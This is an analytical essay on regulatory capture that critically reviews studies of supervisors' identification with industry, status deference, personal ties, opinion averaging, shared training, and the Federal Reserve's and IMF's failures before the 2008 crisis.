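Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, surveyed staff at the two Dutch agencies that supervise finance to find out whether they identify with the industry. The central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, monitors the financial health of banks, insurers and pension funds, while the Authority for the Financial Markets oversees how firms conduct their business. Both researchers worked at the central bank, which published the paper. They sent an anonymous questionnaire to everyone at the two agencies who worked on financial supervision and analysed 254 responses. On average, respondents had spent 4.9 years in the financial industry before becoming supervisors and about six years as supervisors since.

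The questionnaire measured sector identification with six statements, which supervisors rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". Another was that they usually said "we" rather than "they" when talking about the sector. The average score was 3.2, on the disagreeing side of the midpoint of 4. Professional identification, measured with statements such as "Being a supervisor is an important part of who I am", averaged 4.5.

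The outcome was how well supervisors thought they did their jobs. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't obtain ratings from managers and instead asked respondents how their boss would rate them on statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties". The main results from Veltrop and de Haan are below. A simple correlation measures the relationship between two things directly, while a regression coefficient measures it after allowing for the other factors in the model. Both run from about −1 to +1 here, and zero means no linear relationship.

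| Relationship | Simple correlation | Regression coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Years in the industry and sector identification | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| Years as a supervisor and sector identification | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Sector identification and self-rated performance | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Professional identification and self-rated performance | +0.22 | +0.23 |
| Years in the industry and self-rated performance | −0.10 | −0.09 |

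Supervisors who had worked longer in finance identified with the sector slightly more. Ten more years in finance went with a rise of roughly 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. The correlation was 0.17, so years in the industry account for about 3% of the variation in sector identification and are a poor guide to how strongly an individual supervisor identifies with the sector.

Sector identification also rose slightly with years spent as a supervisor. The paper's discussion section reports that time at the agency had no effect, but the regression coefficient of +0.14 is statistically significant. Supervisors may gradually come to identify with the firms they examine, or those who dislike the industry may leave sooner. A survey conducted at a single point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

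Supervisors who identified strongly with the financial sector did not, as a group, report noticeably worse work than their colleagues. The simple correlation between sector identification and self-rated performance is only −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. A negative relationship appears once the analysis takes professional identification into account. The paper's table gives this adjusted coefficient as −0.17, while the text gives it as +0.18 but describes it as negative. The published correlations among the three measures alone imply a coefficient of about −0.16, so the negative result is arithmetically sound. The simple comparison hid it because supervisors who identified with the sector also tended to identify with their profession, and those who identified with their profession rated their own performance higher.

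The effect was also small in practical terms. With the other factors held constant, a supervisor who scored one point higher on sector identification rated her own performance about 0.12 points lower on a seven-point scale. The indirect effect of industry experience was even smaller. A supervisor with about six more years in finance would be expected to rate herself about 0.02 points lower because of greater identification with the sector.

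The relationship was stronger among supervisors who identified weakly with their profession. The coefficient linking sector identification to performance is about −0.37 for supervisors one standard deviation below the average on professional identification, and close to zero for those one standard deviation above it. This matches the worked example, in which a professional norm opposes the industry's, and is the basis for the suggestion that a strong professional identity might protect supervisors.

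Self-rated performance is a poor measure of leniency. The average answer was 6.1 out of 7, so most supervisors thought their boss would rate them highly. Their answers correlated at only 0.17 with the formal evaluations they reported, and several wouldn't report one. Leniency might also be what a supervisor's boss wants, so the most lenient staff in a thoroughly captured agency could get the best ratings. Veltrop and de Haan go beyond what they measured when they write that supervisors from the industry are "more lenient".

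The survey cannot establish cause and effect either. Supervisors who feel they are doing badly may become less attached to their profession and more attached to the industry they used to work in. Veltrop and de Haan tried to address this by using earlier years in the industry as an "instrument", meaning a variable that should affect performance only through sector identification. But those years could affect performance in other ways. A former banker may know more about how banks hide losses, or may find public-sector work frustrating.

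*Supervising Your In-Group?*, a 2026 follow-up by Veltrop and other colleagues, addressed the main weakness. It combined an experiment with a survey of supervisors at two Dutch agencies, and found that those who identified with the financial sector supervised it more leniently. Industry experience increased leniency indirectly, by increasing identification, and this indirect effect was weaker among supervisors with a strong professional identity. These results match the pattern the 2014 paper had proposed and, because they measure leniency itself, are much better evidence for Kwak's identity mechanism than the earlier survey. But both studies come from the same small country and largely from the same line of research, and supervisors may act differently in an experiment than with a bank whose managers can argue back.

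### Auditors and ship inspectors

Like bank examiners, company auditors work closely with the people they have to judge, in their case those who prepared the client's accounts. In a 2007 study of 252 practising auditors, Michael Bamber and Venkataraman Iyer found that auditors identified with their clients, and that those who identified more were more likely to accept the client's preferred position in a dispute. More experienced auditors and those who identified more with their profession were less likely to give way.

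Unlike a supervisor, an auditor works for a firm that the client pays and can leave, so the auditor has a financial reason to keep the client happy. Auditors may also come to like clients who matter to their careers. Bamber and Iyer's result shows that identifying with a client and giving way to it go together in a job that resembles supervision. It is weaker evidence that identification would have the same effect without the money.

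*Mitigating ingroup bias in regulatory firms* (Park, Lee and Hahl, 2025) is a larger study, based on real inspections. It followed 86 inspectors at a marine inspection firm through 24,650 inspections of 462 vessels. Inspectors were less stringent with clients who shared salient characteristics with them, and the difference was smaller among more professional inspectors. The study compared changes over time across cases, which removes the effect of permanent differences, such as one ship always being in better condition than another. It did not rely on people to report their own loyalties or rate their own work.

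However, Carnegie Mellon University, where two of the researchers work, notes that they measured stringency by time and treated longer inspections as stricter and more effective, which may not be true everywhere. Inspectors might finish sooner with people like themselves because they understand each other better, or because they trust them without good reason, as the researchers believe. Evidence on how many defects each inspection missed would help decide between these explanations. The inspectors also worked for a private firm with regulatory authority, so they may have faced commercial pressures that government inspectors don't.

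*Ingroup Bias in Regulatory Enforcement and Implications for Food Integrity* (Anwari and Souza Monteiro, 2026) describes a registered experiment in which participants will play food inspectors and decide how much to monitor producers from their own group and from another. The experiment is meant to test whether inspectors monitor their own group less, whether a reminder to be impartial helps, and whether uneven monitoring lets more violations go undetected.

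In the Dutch studies, the auditor study and the ship study, professional identity weakens the effect of belonging to the same group. But a person can be proud of being professional without doing what the profession requires. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The dark side to professionalism* (2022) describes research by Sunita Sah, who argues that people with a high opinion of their own professionalism often have a shallow idea of what it involves, and that this can make them more vulnerable to conflicts of interest. An examiner who is sure that her professionalism protects her from influence may take fewer precautions against it.

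### Status

An official can also defer to people clearly outside her group. An examiner on a government salary may be impressed by investment bankers without ever thinking of them as "we". According to Kwak, people tend to be more generous to those of higher status and more inclined to imitate them.

The economists Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel tested whether status matters when it has nothing to do with the decision at hand. They gave participants a trivia quiz and then named some of them "stars", effectively at random, though participants thought the stars had earned the title. The participants then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, neither gets anything. Stars received higher offers than the other participants did.

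Kwak notes that participants might have thought that people who were good at quizzes deserved more money, or were more likely to reject a low offer. Later experiments by Ball, Eckel and colleagues help to rule out these explanations, because high-status players got better prices in a market even when everyone could see that the experimenters had assigned status at random.

The experiments on imitation are more relevant to regulators than those on prices, because getting a better price is different from changing someone's mind. When participants gave to a charity one after another, low-status participants were more likely to copy a high-status person who had given first than high-status participants were to copy a low-status one. In another experiment, players who had to coordinate their choices paid more attention to a signal from a high-status player. Kwak cites no experiment in which the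 person who deferred was a regulator, so his claim about financial officials is an extrapolation from these experiments.

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed an explanation for why people defer to those they admire. Learning a skill alone is slow and can be dangerous, so people benefit from copying those who are already good at it. But an onlooker often can't tell which of a successful person's habits made him successful, and so copies many of them. The learner also shows respect to stay close enough to watch. As a result, prestige spreads beyond the skill that earned it. Henrich and Gil-White cite a society in which people listen more to great turtle hunters on public matters, although skill at hunting turtles isn't evidence of political skill.

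If they are right, status should influence people most when an answer is hard to check. A bank examiner faced with a complicated financial product is often in that position. She can't easily tell whether a trader's opinion about its risk comes from the skill that made him rich, or whether he got rich through luck or something else.

People may also copy prestigious people to gain prestige themselves. Kwak cites experiments in which participants gave up money for status that brought them no material advantage. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that people mark their social position by their cultural judgements, which are harder to buy than possessions. Kwak suggests that knowing and accepting the latest financial theories similarly marked regulators as sophisticated before the crisis.

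Association with finance conferred a lot of status. The economists Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef estimated that Americans in finance earned about the same as similarly educated workers elsewhere until 1990, but about 50% more by 2006. For top executives, the gap reached 250%. By Kwak's account, at the peak, 40% of Princeton graduates who went straight into work joined the finance industry. The industry's leaders gave large sums to universities and concert halls, and novels and films made their lives look glamorous even when the writers disapproved.

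Bankers' high pay could lead an ambitious official to admire them, but it could also lead him to want a job like theirs, and either motive could explain the same lenient decision. Some people also respond to great wealth with resentment or suspicion. The pay gap therefore shows only that the conditions for status influence were present. It would take something like the messenger test to show that status actually influenced officials.

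### When deference is reasonable

Officials should listen to people who know more than they do. Kwak accepts that it may be reasonable to defer to someone with a relevant advanced degree, and that academics' support for a theory may be a good sign that it is correct.

As with the messenger test, someone's status should count only if its source has a bearing on the question. A trader's salary is relevant to a model of loan losses only to the extent that he earned it by judging such losses well. Even real experts don't all deserve equal trust, because some have a stake in the answer.

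Suppose Clara, the examiner who admires a bank's head of risk, thinks the bank's reserve is equally likely to be adequate or inadequate. She asks an independent expert, who would approve 80% of adequate reserves and 20% of inadequate ones. If the expert approves this reserve, she should raise her estimate of the chance that it is adequate to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. The head of risk knows just as much but has a reason to defend the bank's figures, and would approve 80% of adequate reserves and 60% of inadequate ones. Approval from the head of risk should therefore raise her estimate only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. If Clara admires the head of risk so much that she goes to 80% anyway, she is right about the expertise but overlooks the bank's interest in the answer.

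Actual cases are harder because nobody knows these percentages. Before the crisis, regulators had to decide whether banks could set their capital requirements using value-at-risk models, which estimate how much a bank could lose over a given period at a chosen level of probability. The existing international rules treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. Famous economists supported the new models, but the models had been tested little in practice. Several leading financial economists, including Nobel prizewinners, also favoured efficient markets and financial innovation more generally.

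A regulator who couldn't follow the mathematics had good reason to prefer the new approach to a rule she knew was crude, but much less reason to let banks hold less capital because of it before anyone knew how the models would perform in a crisis. The economists' prestige was evidence that the mathematics was sound, but not that the data used in the models covered enough bad years.

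## Personal ties and the spread of opinion through networks

Relationships are Kwak's third mechanism. Knowing a banker could influence an examiner in two ways. She may be reluctant to harm or disappoint him, even when she is sure his bank's reserves are too low. Or she may hear his opinions so much more often than other people's that she comes to share them. Reluctance affects her actions but not her beliefs, so her agency could address it by giving the file to a colleague who has never met him. Reassigning the file would help much less if she had come to agree with him and had already persuaded the colleague.

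### Reluctance to disappoint people one knows

In November 2009 the blogger Steve Waldman went to a meeting with senior officials at the US Treasury. He wrote afterwards that he had been flattered and grateful, and had left more sympathetic to them: "In other words, I have been corrupted, a little." Kwak, who attended a similar briefing four months later, notes that the Treasury didn't pay anyone's expenses and that the only material benefit was cookies. Here the officials won over a commentator, so personal contact doesn't always work in an industry's favour.

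Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Trust*, measured how much acquaintance affects the way people treat each other when money is at stake. Harvard undergraduates met in pairs and counted the people they both knew. The experimenters then separated them and gave one, the sender, $15. The sender could pass any part of it to the other, the recipient, and the experimenters doubled that amount. The recipient then decided how much, if any, to give back.

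Senders passed on $12.41 on average, and recipients gave back about 45% of what they received. For each extra month the two had known each other, senders passed on about 10 cents more and recipients returned about 0.6 percentage points more, which would add up to about 7 points over a year. Pairs with more friends in common also seemed more generous, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

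The result for length of acquaintance is not very secure either, since it rests on only about 90 pairs. Glaeser and colleagues describe the effect on recipients as significant at the 95% level, but by the figures in their table it falls slightly short of that on the usual two-sided test. Students who arrived together could ask to play together, so many of the pairs who knew each other well had chosen each other. A difference in nationality reduced the share returned by about 17 percentage points, even between people with similar social connections, which is more than twice the estimated effect of a year's acquaintance. Group membership may therefore matter more than personal ties.

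Friends also have a selfish reason to be generous, since they will meet again. The economist Steven Tadelis mostly removed this reason in a trust game by shuffling the pairs at random and often keeping the players anonymous. Kwak reports that people still cooperated less when their partners couldn't see what they had done. They seem to have cared what others thought of them even when a good reputation would bring them no benefit.

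Mas and Moretti (2006), in *Peers at Work*, found something similar among supermarket cashiers, using two years of checkout data from a national chain. The study covered 394 cashiers in six stores (Wilson Quarterly, 2009). Their shifts overlapped only partly, so each cashier's colleagues changed during the day, and managers did not assign the fastest people to the busiest hours. This let Mas and Moretti compare a cashier's speed just before and just after a faster colleague arrived. A cashier worked about 1.7% faster when the average ability of her colleagues rose by 10%.

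The layout of the registers helped to explain why. Cashiers sped up when the faster colleague could see them, but not when they could see her and she couldn't see them, so they were probably responding to being watched rather than being inspired by her speed. They also responded more to colleagues whose shifts often overlapped with theirs, which suggests that they cared most about the opinion of people they would keep meeting.

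Social pressure made the cashiers work harder because their colleagues wanted them to. A slow cashier leaves more customers for everyone else. An examiner's colleagues may want her to be strict, while the bank's managers want her to be lenient, so the effect on her depends partly on who can see what she decides. Kwak argues that relationships need not favour either side, since an agency's actions are, in theory, equally visible to all. That is roughly true of rule-writing, but supervisors make most of their judgements in confidence. The bank's managers soon learn that an examiner has rejected their figures, while the depositors she was protecting may never hear of it.

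Regulators may also act differently depending on who is watching. In another experiment Kwak describes, people playing two-person games were more aggressive when members of their own group were watching and more deferential in front of another group. An examiner might therefore press a bank harder when her own team is present than when she is alone with its managers.

The legal scholar Errol Meidinger called the people who regularly deal with one another over regulation a "regulatory community", whose members influence one another and "desire each other's respect". *Regulatory Culture* (Meidinger, 1987) proposed a framework for studying regulators and did not test it, but its description fits what the cashiers did. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite suggested a more mundane motive, that regulators cooperate with firms because they want a "conflict-free work life". This motive doesn't require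 a personal tie, because arguing with strangers is unpleasant too, and an examiner who gives way to avoid an argument may not care what the banker thinks of her.

One reason Kwak gives for expecting personal ties to favour industry is that officials and company staff often move in the same circles, partly because so many people move between government and industry jobs. At the Louisiana office of the Minerals Management Service, which inspected offshore oil platforms, one employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms. The employee said that inspectors and company staff had grown up in the same towns and some had been friends all their lives, so even an inspector who didn't want to return to the industry would have had friends in it.

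The other reason is that companies have the resources to keep meeting regulators. While American agencies were writing detailed rules after the financial crisis, the chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, estimated that more than 90% of its 475 meetings over five months had been with larger institutions or corporations. Consumer groups had campaigned while Congress was debating the law, but they had far fewer people to send to meetings month after month. Kwak thinks the balance may be more even in some areas of environmental policy, where large campaigning organisations can maintain similar contact with regulators.

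### Learning by repeated averaging

Those meetings could also change what officials believe. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of how opinions spread through a group. Each person starts with an estimate and gives fixed weights, adding up to 1, to herself and the people she listens to. In each round, everyone uses her weights to average the current estimates and adopts the result as her new estimate.

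Suppose a firm's expert puts the risk of some failure at 2%, an outside critic puts it at 10%, and the regulator starts at 6%. The expert and the critic are both stubborn. Each gives a weight of 0.9 to his own opinion and 0.1 to the regulator's, and they don't listen to each other. The regulator gives 0.5 to her own opinion, 0.4 to the expert, whom she sees often, and 0.1 to the critic. After one round her estimate is

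0.5 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.8%

and the process then repeats with the new estimates.

| Round | Firm's expert | Regulator | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| 30 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4.3% |

All three end up at 4%. With these weights, four times the expert's estimate plus the other two estimates gives the same total after every round. That total starts at 4 × 2 + 6 + 10 = 24. Once all three agree, it equals six times their shared estimate, so that estimate is 4%. The expert's initial estimate counts four times as much as the regulator's in the final result because the regulator gives the expert a weight of 0.4 and he gives her only 0.1.

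If she gave the expert and the critic 0.25 each, she would stay at 6% and the others would gradually move to 6% too. If she gave 0.4 to the critic and 0.1 to the expert, all three would end up at 8%. Nobody lies, pays or hides anything in any of these cases, and the three people always start with the same opinions, so the results differ only because the regulator divides her attention differently.

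The group's final opinion also depends on how stubborn its members are. Suppose the regulator still favours the expert, but the expert becomes more open-minded and gives her opinion a weight of 0.3. The group then settles at 5.6% instead of 4%. A company whose staff all hold firmly to the same view may therefore influence a regulator more than one whose staff are willing to learn from her.

The model doesn't show that 4% is wrong. If the true risk is 2%, the regulator's contact with the expert has improved her estimate. She would be right to give his opinion a weight of 0.4 if his past forecasts had been four times as useful as the critic's, but not if her only reason was that she saw him four times as often.

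The model is also crude. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare caution that repeated averaging typically has little basis in rational learning, and suggest that it may better describe how people change their opinions or tastes. Real people also change whom they listen to, and a critic who saw the regulator drifting towards the firm might stop trusting her. If he ignored her completely and the other weights stayed the same, everyone in the model would eventually adopt his 10%, because he would be the only one who never moved. In practice, people often learn to discount someone like that. The model is more useful for showing how uneven attention can shift an opinion than for predicting where a real agency will end up.

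### Hearing one opinion several times

In repeated averaging, people treat their own earlier opinions as new information when others repeat them back, a mistake people also make in ordinary life. By the second round, the expert's estimate of 2.4% already includes a tenth of the regulator's own starting opinion, but the regulator averages it in as if all of it were new.

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, built a theory on persuasion bias, their term for the failure to allow for repetition in what one hears. An opinion that reaches someone through several friends seems to have several independent supporters, even if all the friends got it from the same person. In their model, a person's influence on a group depends on how well connected he is as well as how accurate.

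When Clara, the examiner who admires a bank's head of risk, hears him approve the bank's reserve, her estimate that it is adequate should rise only from 50% to about 57%. If two friends then tell her the reserve is fine, repeating what he told them, she has learned nothing new. But if she treats the three statements as independent, she multiplies the odds by 4/3 for each and reaches about 70%. Hearing it five times would take her to about 81%, slightly more than a single approval from the independent expert would have justified.

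She makes this mistake even though she favours no one and correctly discounts the head of risk's word each time she hears it. She could prevent the error by asking each friend how he knew, but people seldom ask this in conversation, and the friends may have forgotten where they heard it. The problem is probably worse in small fields where most people know one another, which may include AI safety research.

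The same theory predicts that opinions on different subjects will come to line up along a single scale. In the averaging example, the regulator is about a fifth of the way from the expert to the critic after five rounds. If she used the same weights for every question, she would soon be about that far from the expert's view toward the critic's on each one, wherever she had started. An agency whose staff agreed with firms about equally on unrelated technical questions would fit this pattern, but a shared ideology among the staff could also produce it. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator would need to know what the staff thought before they met the firms.

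### Auditors and football referees

Evidence from real decisions is easier to find for auditors than for regulators. In *Do School Ties Between Auditors and Client Executives Influence Audit Outcomes?*, Guan, Su and colleagues (2016) found that auditors of listed companies in China were more likely to give a favourable opinion on a company's accounts when they had attended the same university as its executives, especially if the company was in financial trouble.

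The companies with these ties were also more likely to correct their earnings downward later, which suggests that some of the favourable opinions were mistaken and didn't just reflect a better understanding of the company by auditors who knew its executives. The auditors with ties also earned higher fees, so money may explain part of their leniency. The study can't fully separate friendship from group loyalty, since two graduates of the same university may never have met.

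Football referees are a cleaner example of social pressure because they have little to learn from a crowd. A referee decides how much time to add at the end of a match to make up for stoppages. Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast (2005), in *Favoritism Under Social Pressure*, found that referees in Spain's top league added more time when the home team was narrowly behind and less when it was narrowly ahead. Both choices help the home team. The referees could have been responding to something other than the crowd, such as how the home team behaved near the end of a close match.

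When the Covid-19 pandemic emptied the stadiums, researchers could compare matches with and without spectators. Bryson, Dolton and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Effects of an Absent Crowd on Performances and Refereeing Decisions During Covid-19*, found that referees gave visiting teams fewer yellow cards when there was no crowd. The visitors may have played less roughly, so the change may not be due entirely to the referees. The two studies together still make it likely that people trained to be neutral are somewhat influenced by those watching them. However, pressure from a crowd of shouting strangers is very different from pressure from a banker the examiner has lunch with, and the football results can't indicate how strong the banker's influence would be.

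### When local supervisors got more power

A reform in China that gave more power to the supervisors nearest the banks led to more penalties. If contact with bankers mainly made supervisors lenient, it should have led to fewer. Dessein, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Subordinates in Charge*, studied penalties at 5,429 bank branches over about ten years. Until 2015, the national regulator's local offices gathered most of the information about the branches in their area, but its head office in Beijing usually made the final decision on penalties. The reform let the local offices decide alone on penalties for branches of local banks. Supervision of the 18 national banks did not change, so their branches served as a comparison.

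In an average year, about 11% of branches received a penalty. After the reform, the chance of a penalty rose by 6.3 to 8.8 percentage points more at local banks than at national ones, a difference equal to 57 to 80% of that average. Dessein and colleagues report the same range in the August 2026 version of the paper.

The local officials were geographically much closer to the banks than Beijing was. They worked in the same prefecture, an administrative area that typically has a little over three million people. The reform changed who made the decision but did not change the distance between examiner and banker. Dessein and colleagues did not measure friendships or other personal ties. They assume that local officials were more lenient than Beijing, mainly because of local political interests, and support this with evidence that banks received fewer penalties when local governments owned more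 of their shares.

They explain the result with a model in which a lenient official does more harm as an adviser than as a decision-maker. Suppose the seriousness of a bank's conduct is equally likely to fall anywhere from −100 to 100, and anything above zero deserves a fine of that amount. The head office wants to impose that fine. The local official wants it to be 20 lower, with no fine for conduct rated below 20.

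When the head office decides, it knows that the local official has a reason to understate problems, so it can rely on him only to say whether a case is serious. If he says it is, the head office imposes a fine of 80. At a seriousness of 60 he would like a fine of 40, so a fine of 80 and no fine are equally far from what he wants. He therefore reports only the cases above 60, which are a fifth of all banks. If he makes the decision himself, he fines every bank above 20, which is two-fifths of them, and the average fine is 40. Letting him decide doubles the number of fines and halves their average size, even though his leniency has not changed.

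The Chinese data fit this pattern. Average fines at local banks fell relative to those at national banks, while the amounts became more varied. If local officials had simply become stricter, or the banks had started behaving worse, the average fine should have risen. Penalties also rose more in places further from Beijing, where the head office presumably had less information of its own.

Many small fines could also be a way for officials to look busy, and Dessein and colleagues say they can't rule out fear of punishment by Beijing as a motive. But branches of local banks became more cautious after the reform, charging the same borrowers about 0.3 percentage points more interest and making smaller loans. This suggests the banks took the new supervision seriously.

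The study is good evidence that people close to a bank can supervise it better when they have the power to act on what they know. It is much weaker evidence that personal ties are harmless, because it compares the same local officials before and after they gained authority. In the study's model, this authority stops helping if the officials' bias is large enough. Dessein and colleagues point out that earlier research mostly found central supervisors stricter than independent local ones. They think local bias is easier to contain when, as in China, the central office appoints the heads of the local offices and sets their goals.

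Repullo (2017), in *Hierarchical Bank Supervision*, models the same trade-off in deciding when to close a failing bank. The local supervisor is more reluctant to close it, but can find out more easily whether it is solvent. Moving supervisors further away to reduce their sympathy for bankers could therefore deprive an agency of information it needs. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, found signs of this problem after a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices. The banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time, which increased their risk of failure.

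## Shared training and a common picture of risk

Moving an examiner away from bankers doesn't change what she learned before she met any. Ines, the examiner who decided from the file alone, trusted the bank's memo because she thought of bankers as her sort of people. Even if she had no feelings about bankers, she would still have learned loan valuation from the same textbooks as the bank's risk managers, and she might accept their figure because she would have calculated the same one.

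### Agreement without contact

A degree in finance or economics teaches students what competent work looks like. They learn a set of standard models, and someone who argues without a model can sound like an amateur even when she is right. They learn names for certain dangers, such as default and inflation, and later tend to look for the dangers they can name. They also learn to treat some questions as settled, so an examiner who asks whether banks should sell a product at all, when her colleagues are discussing how to price it, may seem naive.

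*Preventing Economists' Capture* (Zingales, 2014) compares specialists in derivatives to nuclear engineers, who are likely to think nuclear power can solve the world's problems. An unusually large share of France's political and administrative elite trained as engineers at one school, the École Polytechnique, and France relies on nuclear power more than any other country. This illustrates how training could influence policy but doesn't prove that it did, because France also has little oil or gas and might have built the same power stations under leaders with different training.

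People who learned the same method also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement less informative. Suppose several experts estimate a bank's losses. Each expert's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *ρ*. If an agency averages *n* estimates, the variance of the error in the average is

*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*

If the experts' errors are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and asking two experts reduces the variance to 0.5. If they all trained in the same way and *ρ* is 0.8, asking two reduces it only to 0.9, and asking a hundred reduces it to about 0.8. The agency would therefore do better with two experts whose errors are unrelated than with a hundred who share the same training. The same would be true in AI safety if testers and developers had learned the field from the same papers.

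Experts also agree when their shared method is right, so finding out whether it has misled them requires looking at what they overlooked and why.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, publishes full transcripts of its meetings after five years. In *Seeing Like the Fed*, Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) used them to study why the committee was so slow to recognise the financial crisis. According to an earlier version, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, they applied topic modelling to the transcripts from 2000 to 2008. This statistical technique finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. They then read the transcripts closely to check the results.

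Macroeconomics, the study of whole economies, dominated the committee's conversations throughout. Members discussed the housing market, subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit) and the securities that banks made from those mortgages as separate subjects, and never connected them to explain how foreclosures could threaten the wider economy. Even after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, they showed surprisingly little recognition that a serious economic meltdown was under way.

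Fligstein and colleagues also found that the committee generally interpreted uncomfortable facts favourably, a habit they call "positive asymmetry". They blame macroeconomic theory for much of the failure, because it made the links between mortgages, securities and the economy hard to see.

An interest-rate committee would talk mostly about macroeconomics whatever its members had studied, so that finding is weak evidence by itself. The failure to connect the subjects is better evidence, though the committee's routines may have helped to keep them apart. A stronger test would compare the committee with people of similar ability but different training who were following the same events.

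Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015), in *What Were They Thinking?*, offer a somewhat different explanation. They argue that the Federal Reserve relied on its ability to limit the damage after a financial disturbance, and that its routines sustained this belief. For a summary on the economics website VoxEU, they counted the committee's mentions of two products that became notorious in the crisis: collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by bundles of loans) and credit default swaps (which work like insurance against default). The committee hardly mentioned either between 2004 and 2006. Mentions jumped in 2007, when markets were already in trouble, and fell again in 2008. The summary describes the Federal Reserve as "aware but largely unconcerned".

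Failing to see a danger is a different problem from seeing it and expecting to cope, though both may have affected different members of the committee at different times. Neither account requires bankers to have persuaded anyone. The committee's picture of the economy came largely from academic macroeconomics, and on this evidence the financial industry benefited from that picture without having supplied it. The transcripts therefore support the idea of a shared blind spot better than they support Buiter's charge that the Federal Reserve had absorbed Wall Street's outlook.

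### The International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the economies of its member countries and is supposed to warn them of danger. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), a report by the IMF's own Independent Evaluation Office, found that the IMF gave few clear warnings between 2004 and 2007. The IMF had largely endorsed the policies and financial practices of the United States and Britain, and its main message was continued optimism.

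The evaluators partly blamed groupthink, which they defined as the tendency of a cohesive group to consider issues only within a certain paradigm without challenging its basic premises. Most staff were macroeconomists, who generally believed that market discipline and self-regulation would keep financial institutions out of serious trouble and that crises were unlikely in rich countries. The type of model they most respected included money and asset markets in only the most rudimentary way. In 2009 the IMF's chief economist wrote that until recently he had thought of banking and finance as "an issue of relatively little importance for economic fluctuations".

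By the evaluators' account, the staff ignored or misread much of the data they had, including figures on credit growth and household debt, so a lack of data was not the main problem. The staff praised the way banks were spreading risk, though they lacked the data to check it. For years they also warned of a danger that fitted their models, a sudden fall in the dollar caused by trade and borrowing imbalances between countries, and this may have drawn their attention away from the banks.

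The evaluators also saw "perhaps a case of intellectual capture" in the IMF staff's deference to governments and central banks. The staff felt uncomfortable challenging officials in rich countries, who had better access to banking data and employed many highly qualified economists. They were "sometimes in awe of" the officials' reputation and expertise. This resembles Kwak's status mechanism, with one group of public officials deferring to another. If the officials had in turn deferred to the banks, the industry's view could have reached the IMF without any banker talking to its staff.

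The IMF was bolder with emerging economies. It clearly warned Latvia about overheating and weaknesses in its banks, and it raised the alarm about others even when their data were poor, so its staff knew how to recognise a credit boom. They may have believed that rich countries' markets were too sophisticated to fail, but they also had reason to fear those countries' governments. Several senior staff members said that voicing strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", and others thought management would side with a large country's government in any dispute. A macroeconomist who kept quiet out of fear had a material motive, and the evaluators could not measure how much of the silence came from fear and how much from sincere agreement.

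They recommended hiring more financial specialists, including analysts with experience in financial markets. They had found that macroeconomists undervalued such specialists' skills. If they were right, the IMF's staff knew too little about the industry, and more contact with it would have helped.

### Value-at-risk

Regulators sometimes adopt an industry's measuring tools as well as its theories. Value-at-risk, the loss estimate that banks used to set their capital before the crisis, began as a tool for their own managers. JPMorgan published its version in 1994. Two years later the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, let banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate the capital they had to hold against trading losses. A bank had to estimate the ten-day loss it should exceed only 1% of the time and multiply that by at least three.

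Suppose a bank's daily gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $10 million. It should lose more than 2.33 standard deviations, or about $23 million, on only one day in 100. If each day is independent of the others, the ten-day figure is the one-day figure times the square root of ten, or about $74 million. Multiplying by three gives a capital requirement of about $221 million.

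The result depends heavily on which years the bank's data come from. If those years were calm and the true standard deviation then rises to $40 million, the bank will lose more than $23 million on about 28 days in 100.

Value-at-risk also ignores how large the worst losses are. A trader who insures other firms against a rare default might earn $1 million in a normal month but have a 0.5% chance each month of losing $500 million. On average he loses about $1.5 million a month. Yet he makes money in 199 months out of 200, so at the 99% level his value-at-risk is zero, and multiplying it by three makes no difference. An examiner could find no mistake in the bank's calculation and still miss the danger.

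In 2016 the Basel Committee adopted a standard based on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. For this trader, that average is about $99 million. Regulators were able to find a better measure, but they chose it only after the crisis.

Regulators can use a bank's own tool without being captured. This one replaced a cruder rule, banks had the most detailed data on their trading, and the multiplier suggests that regulators did not fully trust the models' results. The case for capture would be stronger if regulators had accepted weaknesses in the banks' method that they would have rejected in a consumer group's, but nobody can run that messenger test on a decision made in 1996.

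### Can academic economists act as a check?

Zingales, himself a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argues that economists are subject to most of the pressures they blame for capturing regulators. He therefore thinks a regulator who doubts her own picture of risk may not get much help from a university economist.

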